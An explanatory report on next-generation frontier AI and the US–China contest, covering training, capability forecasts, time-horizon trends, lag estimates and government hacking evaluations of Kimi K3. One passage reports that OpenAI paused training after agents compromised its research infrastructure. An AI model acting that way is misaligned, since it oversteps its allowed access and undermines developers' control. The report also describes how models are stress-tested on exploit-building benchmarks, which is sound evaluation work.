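# Next-generation frontier AI and the competition between the United States and rival states

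## Frontier AI and why states compete over it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write software, answer scientific questions, operate computers and carry out long tasks with little supervision. American companies build most of the best ones, and Chinese companies follow close behind. The next generation consists of models that are planned, in training or built but not yet released. Many developers, officials and analysts expect these models to matter much more than current ones for economic growth, espionage and war. Some of them conclude that the United States should race to keep its lead over its rivals, above all China.

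This development might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, or to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On 29 September 2026, however, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order applies the new term to whatever US law already defines as AI. A federal document can therefore call a program that recommends films "super intelligence", although the word keeps its earlier meaning elsewhere.

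### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. The weights are stored in a very large file, and anyone with a copy of it and enough chips can run the model.

Developers start with random weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the network learns to make predictions from an enormous collection of text, images and audio, much of it from the internet. Text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program calculates a loss of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that really came next. The loss is about 0.1 if *p* was 0.9 and about 6.9 if *p* was 0.001. The program then shifts every weight slightly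 in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network picks up grammar and chemistry because they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in.

All this takes compute, the processing power of AI chips. A common rule of thumb is that pre-training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights and 20 trillion tokens of data would therefore need 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. That would take a single chip sustaining 10¹⁵ operations a second about 3,800 years, or 20,000 such chips about ten weeks. Real projects are of roughly this size or larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system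 from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further, mainly with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Some scores come from people's preferences between answers. In mathematics and programming, software can check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. This doesn't require a person to judge each attempt, so developers can do it on a vast scale.

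This kind of training produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also connect models to web browsers, memory and other software so that they can work through tasks as agents instead of answering one question at a time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from training after the first stage and from extra compute when models are used. Earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data.

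A country needs chips both to train its AI models and to run them. A state with an excellent model but few chips can run only a small number of copies, and those copies have less time to reason about each problem. This is why US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to foreign users, are so prominent in the debate.

Developers release their models in two ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests, repair faults and cut off a customer or a whole country. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists the benefits of open weights as private hosting, tailoring to particular tasks, open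 collaboration and some kinds of safety research. But users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the model after release.

The difference between open-weight and closed models matters a great deal for competition between states. People in any country can download an open-weight model the day it is released. To benefit from a closed model, a rival must buy access, steal the weights or use distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's outputs.

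Closed development also means that outsiders know little about systems that companies use only internally, a gap in the evidence that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out. Comparisons between American and Chinese models therefore usually cover only released models, and either side may have better ones that it has not released.

### Who builds the models and who tests them

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary in Fortune (Gul, 2026), describes the American frontier as largely a contest among three companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models.

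China's field is more crowded. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. The e-commerce company Alibaba makes the Qwen family, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, makes models including Seedance, one of the strongest video generators. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models and considers this a strength, because China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of them failed. American laboratories mostly keep their models closed, while Chinese ones have released many with open weights. That difference may be fading. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes Chinese laboratories as starting to keep their best models to themselves.

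These companies all publish test results for their own products and have reason to prefer flattering ones. Two government bodies provide a check. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. Its tasks also include assessing adversaries' systems, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page's title is the body's new name, which uses "Super Intelligence" in the government's broad sense. The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. By December 2025 it had two years of testing to draw on, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

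The two bodies sometimes work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. Private firms also test models, including Artificial Analysis, which supplied the rankings in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story on China's progress.

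"Independent" here means independent of the companies. CAISI takes part in the competition between countries, since its listed duties include work to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". This doesn't invalidate its measurements, but they are more credible when the British institute or a private tester gets similar results.

### Why "rival states" mostly means China

The United States has several adversaries, but only China competes with it in building frontier models. A state that cannot build one can still do harm with a model it downloads or rents. Anthropic says China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories trying to build frontier models. Anthropic has a commercial stake in this claim, because it sells models in competition with Chinese ones and wants the government to restrict its competitors' access to chips.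 But other evidence supports the claim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of language models from the United States, China, France, Canada, South Korea and Switzerland, and none from Russia, Iran or North Korea. The list is only illustrative, but apart from China, every foreign country on it is a friend or partner of the United States.

The two governments care about frontier models partly because the same abilities have civilian and military uses. A system that helps a web browser's makers find and repair flaws will also find flaws that an intelligence service can exploit. Anthropic adds that advanced models could speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and could automate surveillance and repression that now require human enforcers. It also says the political system in which the best models appear will shape the rules for their use. Chinese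 officials are worried too. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make software vulnerabilities easier to find and turn into weapons, ABC News reported.

Not everyone agrees that "race" is the right word for this competition. Gul sees American companies making long-shot attempts at AGI while China focuses more on practical applications and on diffusion, the spread of the technology through its economy. If so, the two countries have somewhat different goals. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a Brookings podcast discussion from June 2026, also discusses their differing strategies. Even Anthropic, which wants the United States to lead, objects that the word suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It prefers to describe a continuing contest on four fronts: the capability of models, their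 adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability through the economic changes they bring.

### Timeline

- October 2022: The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which introduces a mass public to general-purpose AI.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, a cheaper rival to American models, and US technology shares fall sharply.
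- April 2026: Anthropic gives selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model adept at finding software flaws.
- June 2026: The Chinese food-delivery company Meituan releases LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips.
- July 2026: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches third place in Artificial Analysis's world ranking.
- September 2026: President Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".
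- December 2026: UK AISI reports that an open-weight Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on new hacking tests.

### The argument for American leadership

People who want the United States to race seldom set out their reasoning in full. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Far more capable AI systems are coming soon.
2. The United States is ahead in building them.
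3. It can keep or widen that lead.
4. A lead in models becomes national power.
5. Falling behind would be worse than the dangers of racing.

Therefore the United States should race.

Anthropic's paper contains a version of every premise, several with figures. The company expects transformative AI by 2028. It cites uncertain estimates that put American models at least several months ahead, and thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects frontier AI to shape the military balance, and considers Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI among the greatest threats to a safe transition.

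Anthropic fears that a close contest would push companies on both sides to release models without proper safety tests, and it wants the United States to have a long lead partly to relieve that pressure. "Racing" can therefore mean building faster at home or slowing the rival down, and a person may favour one policy and oppose the other.

The claim that far more capable AI systems are coming soon is a factual claim about the future, so for now the evidence consists of trends and forecasts. The claim also needs a definition of "far more" and a date for "soon", or no outcome could refute it.

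Whether the United States is ahead is the easiest of the factual questions to check, provided that people say what they are measuring. One measure is the calendar lead, the number of months since the leader reached the capability the follower has now. Another is the capability gap, or how much more the leader's models can do than the follower's at the same moment. If progress doubles in speed while the follower stays six months behind, the calendar lead is unchanged but the capability gap roughly doubles.

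The claim that America can keep or widen its lead is also factual, but it depends on what governments do. Evaluating it requires comparing, for example, how China's laboratories would fare with fewer American chips and how they would fare otherwise, and only one of those outcomes can be observed. This leaves much room for disagreement among people who have read the same evidence.

Whether better models make a country more powerful is mostly a question of fact. It depends on whether armies, companies and foreign customers adopt the models and benefit from them, but people also have to judge what counts as power. One country might lead in cyber operations while its rival supplies the AI that most of the world uses, and nobody could tell from test scores which country is stronger.

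The claim that falling behind would be worse than the dangers of racing is a judgement that rests partly on facts. Suppose that racing lowers the chance of Chinese dominance by *a* and raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, by *b*. If *D* is how bad Chinese dominance would be and *C* is how bad the catastrophe would be, then racing is worthwhile when *a* × *D* is greater than *b* × *C*, leaving aside its other effects. The values of *a* and *b* are matters of fact, however hard to estimate, but *D* and *C* depend on what a person values. With invented figures of ten percentage points for *a* and two for *b*, racing makes sense to someone who thinks the catastrophe would be three times as bad as Chinese dominance, but not to someone who thinks it would be ten times as bad because human extinction would be permanent and a dictatorship might not be.

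## What the coming models are expected to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both forecast that far more capable AI will arrive in 2028. Trends in test results give these forecasts some support, especially for programming and mathematics. In spring 2026, outside forecasters typically expected a broader milestone to be reached around 2050.

### Developers' forecasts

Anthropic expects what it calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". On its policy page, Anthropic describes systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in many fields and can work on new scientific problems for days or weeks at a time. "Country" refers to the number of copies that would work at once.

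In its *2028* paper, Anthropic expects this soon because models have been observed to improve predictably as developers add compute and data, a pattern known as scaling laws, and because AI increasingly helps to develop new AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier statement by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, that the country of geniuses could exist "as soon as 2026 or 2027". This is compatible with the *2028* paper because Amodei was giving the earliest date, while 2028 is the expected one. Still, 2026 is nearly over, and the policy page puts such systems "in the next few years".

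Anthropic benefits commercially from the forecast. Its requests for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation sound more urgent if transformative AI is only two years away, and investors will pay more for a company they expect to build it.

OpenAI has set narrower goals. In autumn 2025 it announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it is now aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI says it has reached the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

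The evidence comes from OpenAI's own researchers' sessions with coding agents. An AI classifier identified the sessions with a clear outcome and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This is compatible with OpenAI's definition, since interns have supervisors, but it doesn't show agents completing several days of research alone. OpenAI also wrote the definition, chose the measurements and judged the result, and it sells the kind of agent it was judging. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had succeeded "according to its own metrics".

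Whether OpenAI meets its 2028 target depends partly on its own choices. The company says that it does not yet know how to automate AI research fully and safely, and that it will slow or stop if the risks become unacceptable. It already did so in July 2026, when it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

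On 2 December 2026, Google DeepMind posted two papers in number theory, one of which proves a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from the 1980s about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital (2026), in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, reports that a team of agents did the work with an internal version of Gemini 4, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano. Google sells Gemini and gains from such publicity, but outsiders can check a proof much more easily than a forecast.

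### Extrapolating from the length of tasks

Many independent forecasts start from a trend that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, has tracked since 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks, and averages their successful times to get each task's length. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates instead. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

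*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *k* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, *h*, is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. Suppose that *h* is 40 hours and *k* is 1. The agent would then succeed half the time on tasks of a working week, 80% of the time on tasks of ten hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes.

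The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are based on newcomers, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's latest results from tests of public models. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article that draws on a report in The Information, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task frontier models can complete (their time horizon) doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That rate is plausible given that METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17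 minutes in August 2025. Reaching 40 hours from there takes about four doublings, and the two measurements are 15 months apart, although METR used different sets of tasks for them.

Over a longer period the growth was slower. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the years from 2019 to 2025. The choice between these two rates makes a great difference to any forecast. If *h*₀ is the horizon today and *d* is the doubling time, the horizon after time *T* is *h*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*). Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 gives these results:

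| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon in November 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 400 hours (10 working weeks) | about 4,100 hours (2 working years) |
| 196 days | about 145 hours (under 4 working weeks) | about 530 hours (13 working weeks) |

Mistakes about today's horizon matter less than mistakes about the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at 3.6 months per doubling, that is only about four months of progress. The analyst could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would be more serious because the doubling time itself could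 then be wrong.

Forecasters who extrapolated the trend cautiously have recently guessed too low. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In March, after she had joined METR's staff, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. METR's November figure is close to the top of her January range.

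However, that 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the best models, and METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. By May it warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR is still estimating how long people would need for them. Paying enough professionals to spend months on each task would be slow and expensive, so the measurements will probably become less reliable as the models improve.

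A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the early part of the trend overstates progress. The recent part is less affected, because all the growth since GPT-5 has been above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length.

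Finally, the trend depends on how fast developers can add compute and how much AI speeds up their research. Companies could expand reinforcement learning very quickly when it used a small part of their training compute. Once it uses a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the total, which depends on chips, electricity and money. AI that speeds up AI research counteracts this slowdown. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts progress there at about twice its earlier pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year.

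### Work that computers can check and work that they can't

Progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, where software can score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. On 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. The conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that can be matched to the ordinary sphere by stretching and bending can also be matched to it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that cannot be matched smoothly. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the main result is proved in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

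This result and Google DeepMind's both came from models that the public cannot use. Part of the next generation therefore already exists, and tests of released models understate what the laboratories can do. The results also show that AI can now produce new knowledge, which many people doubted a few years ago. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can easily reject any number of bad proofs, and no comparable check exists for business strategies or military plans.

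Progress on a test called ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the gains reach beyond programming and proofs. The test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1%. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). However, these games are scored by computer too, and developers have had eight months to train on similar ones.

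METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The first result bears on OpenAI's goal for 2028, because a full researcher, unlike an intern, must be able to devise useful experiments.

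Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The largest gap between tests and real work appears in figures from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete in this work with the length he estimates from test scores. At an 80% success rate, the test-based estimates are 33 times as long as the figure for OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the figure for Google's. His figures imply that the models reached 80% success in real work only on tasks that would take a person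 about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's "few days" and Naam's 12 minutes can both be right, because a system may complete some tasks that take days, especially with help, and still fail too often on much shorter ones to reach an 80% success rate. It may also be unfair to count some of the failures, since employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. Naam discusses this objection and the possibility that Anthropic's models are well ahead of the two he examines.

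If the horizon for messy work is 33 times shorter but grows at the same rate, it lags by about five doublings, or 18 months. This is plausible because METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, at different levels. Naam thinks the lag is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but if he is right, forecasts based on METR's tasks will become less accurate for most jobs over time.

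### Falling prices

While the best models improve, any given level of ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

This is an average, and individual cases vary widely. Epoch found that the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a fall of about 750-fold, compared with closer to 50-fold at the average rate. Old tests may exaggerate the trend, because developers learn to build small models that do well on them without being equally good at other things.

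The price falls because developers find better training methods, make smaller models that match older large ones, and run them on better chips. A rival that arrives late can benefit from much of this progress. Suppose the first country able to do a certain kind of job pays $1,000 for each one, or $10 million for 10,000. A country that reaches the same ability a year later, with models as efficient as any available by then, pays about $770,000 for the same number.

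Three things limit this advantage. Epoch's figure covers the cost of using AI, but a latecomer must first train, copy or download a suitable model. Export controls may leave it with worse chips and therefore higher costs. The leader's costs also fall, so it can do existing jobs more cheaply and take on new ones that the latecomer cannot do however much it spends.

The falling cost of a given level of AI ability matters most for tasks where that level is enough. Once a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, a rival needs only to match it to find the same flaws, and Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 on hacking tests within about six months. Last year's ability is worth much less in scientific research or in a contest between attackers and defenders, where the aim is to do better than the other side. A leading country therefore has to use its advantage before others gain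 the same ability, or keep improving its models to stay ahead.

### Why outside forecasters give later dates

The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reports much later dates than the companies do. It asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting competitions, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both answers assume that this happens this century, so including the chance that it doesn't would make the dates later.

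Much of the difference comes from the definitions. Anthropic forecasts AI that surpasses Nobel laureates in "many" fields, and OpenAI's goal for 2028 concerns a single occupation. The panel was asked about every occupation, so its date depends on the last one in which AI overtakes the best professionals. If that happened in most desk jobs by 2030 but not until 2048 in the last few, perhaps diplomacy or child psychiatry, Anthropic's forecast would have been off by only two years and the panel's almost exactly right.

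Differing definitions don't fully explain the disagreement over dates, because Anthropic also expects AI to transform the economy and the military balance within a few years. Forecasts of that transformation differ over bottlenecks. People who expect it later can point to models' failures on tasks that require judgement, the shortage of tasks outside technical fields that can be scored automatically, and the knowledge that employees pick up on the job and never write down. OpenAI itself expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and slow progress. People who expect it sooner think AI will help remove these obstacles, as it already helps write the code for its successors. Current test scores are consistent with both views.

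The date of the poll probably matters least. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, most of the gains on ARC-AGI-3 and the mathematical results of December. Some members would surely give earlier dates now. But METR's exponential trend was already well known, and the time horizon has since grown about as fast as the trend implied. Anyone who trusted the trend would have had little reason to change their mind, and those who doubted that it applied to most jobs can still cite METR's own results on judgement. After seven months of news, the panel's median dates might be several years earlier, but they would hardly be twenty years earlier.

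Some people outside the companies expect a shorter wait. Amadori and colleagues also record an estimate by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and now one of the most prominent voices on its dangers. In 2023 he gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence, or roughly 2028 to 2043. Anthropic's date is at the start of that range, and the panel's medians fall after its end.

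The panel's milestone may be the wrong one for judging competition between states, because a government doesn't need AI that outperforms every lawyer and manager to gain an advantage in hacking, codebreaking or chip design. A computer can check the results of many tasks in these fields, and the evidence for rapid progress is strongest on such tasks.

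## How far ahead the United States is

American companies make the best released AI models, and most estimates of their lead in months fall between four and eight. Some widely quoted assessments suggest a much smaller lead. Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", and Bloomberg Intelligence put it at about 3% in autumn 2026. Both assessments appear in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily. The estimates differ mainly because people measure different things and use different tests.

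Besides the calendar lead and the capability gap, people cite the compute advantage, which is how many times more processing power one side has. More compute helps a country produce good models, but it doesn't prove that the country's models are better.

### How Epoch AI dates the lead

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch AI finds the best Chinese model available, then the last date on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. China's lag on that day is the time between the two dates.

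On 15 December 2025, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which scored 145.3. OpenAI had passed that level on 16 April with o3, which scored 146.8, so the United States was eight months ahead. The best American model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 154.0, which was 8.7 points higher than Qwen3-Max.

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months. The gap never fell below four months, and it peaked at 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

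Epoch AI also compared the best open-weight models with the best closed ones from January to May 2026. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because almost all leading Chinese models had open weights and the American frontier models were closed. The average lag was only four months, but Epoch had used a more lenient rule. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have a higher score outright, the lag was six months.

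The capability gap in those months averaged 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. These figures give little reason to think China caught up much in early 2026.

The same lag in months now means a wider capability gap than it did in 2023, because progress has accelerated. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before.

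Developers also release models only every few weeks or months, so a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. To estimate the lag, one can count from the weaker model, count from the stronger one, or fit a smooth line through the leader's scores, as the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, whose score Epoch had since revised to 153.5, came out that November. Counting from GPT-5 gives a lag of more than eight months, counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives five, and a straight line between the two American scores gives about seven. The analyst prefers fitted lines, which CAISI also uses.

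### How CAISI compares models on its own tests

CAISI gives Chinese and American models the same tests under the same conditions, including some tests it has never published. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro put the model about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026), while DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind.

CAISI's method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to judge students and questions together, since a high mark means less if the questions were easy. It assumes that

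*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*δ* − *θ*))

where *p* is a model's chance of solving a task, *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values of *θ* and *δ* that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold difference in the odds of success.

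On this scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. To express the lag in months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and fits a line through each country's best models. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind the American one, and V4 Pro performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

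DeepSeek got its more favorable answer by using different tests. V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then about two months old, on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests and came within a point of it on a well-known science test. But V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus's 60% on PortBench, in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language. It also scored 46% to Opus's 63% on a set of puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation keeps off the internet. CAISI built PortBench and has not released it, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for it.

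CAISI's earlier evaluations had found the same pattern. In September 2025 it reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. Two months later it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model. Kimi scored within a point of GPT-5 on a broad test of knowledge and slightly higher on a mathematics contest, but it solved only 40% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%. The Chinese models did best on questions with short answers and worst when they had to work as agents.

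The American advantage on price disappeared. In the September 2025 evaluation, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which has a stake in the results. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results, so it could not pick only those on which DeepSeek did badly. But it could still have favoured the kinds of task that American models do best.

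### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, did more than any other release to challenge the idea of a comfortable American lead. It has 2.8 trillion weights and finished just behind the two best American models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on many tests, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot said it had designed K3 for long programming projects, office work and complex reasoning. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI hardware, reports that Moonshot also claimed to have improved "scaling efficiency", roughly the ability gained per unit of compute, about 2.5 times over the previous generation. K3 uses compute efficiently partly because its network activates only 16 of its 896 groups of nodes, called experts, at a time.

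Outside rankings supported much of this. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, reports that K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index, which put it third in the world. K3 came first in building the visible part of websites on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. That lead was small, since a 48-point difference on Arena's scale means people would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time.

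Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China lagged by 6 to 12 months. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six- to eight-month lag. Artificial Analysis's index supports his claim. K3 scored higher than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released on 23 April, so by that measure the lag was less than three months.

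A week after the release, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint assessment of K3's hacking abilities, and the results were much less favourable. One of the two tests they used, ExploitBench, contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and awards points for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can run any program on the target's machine. NIST gives K3's score as 32%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a South China Morning Post story. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

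The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most successful American models.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
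|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

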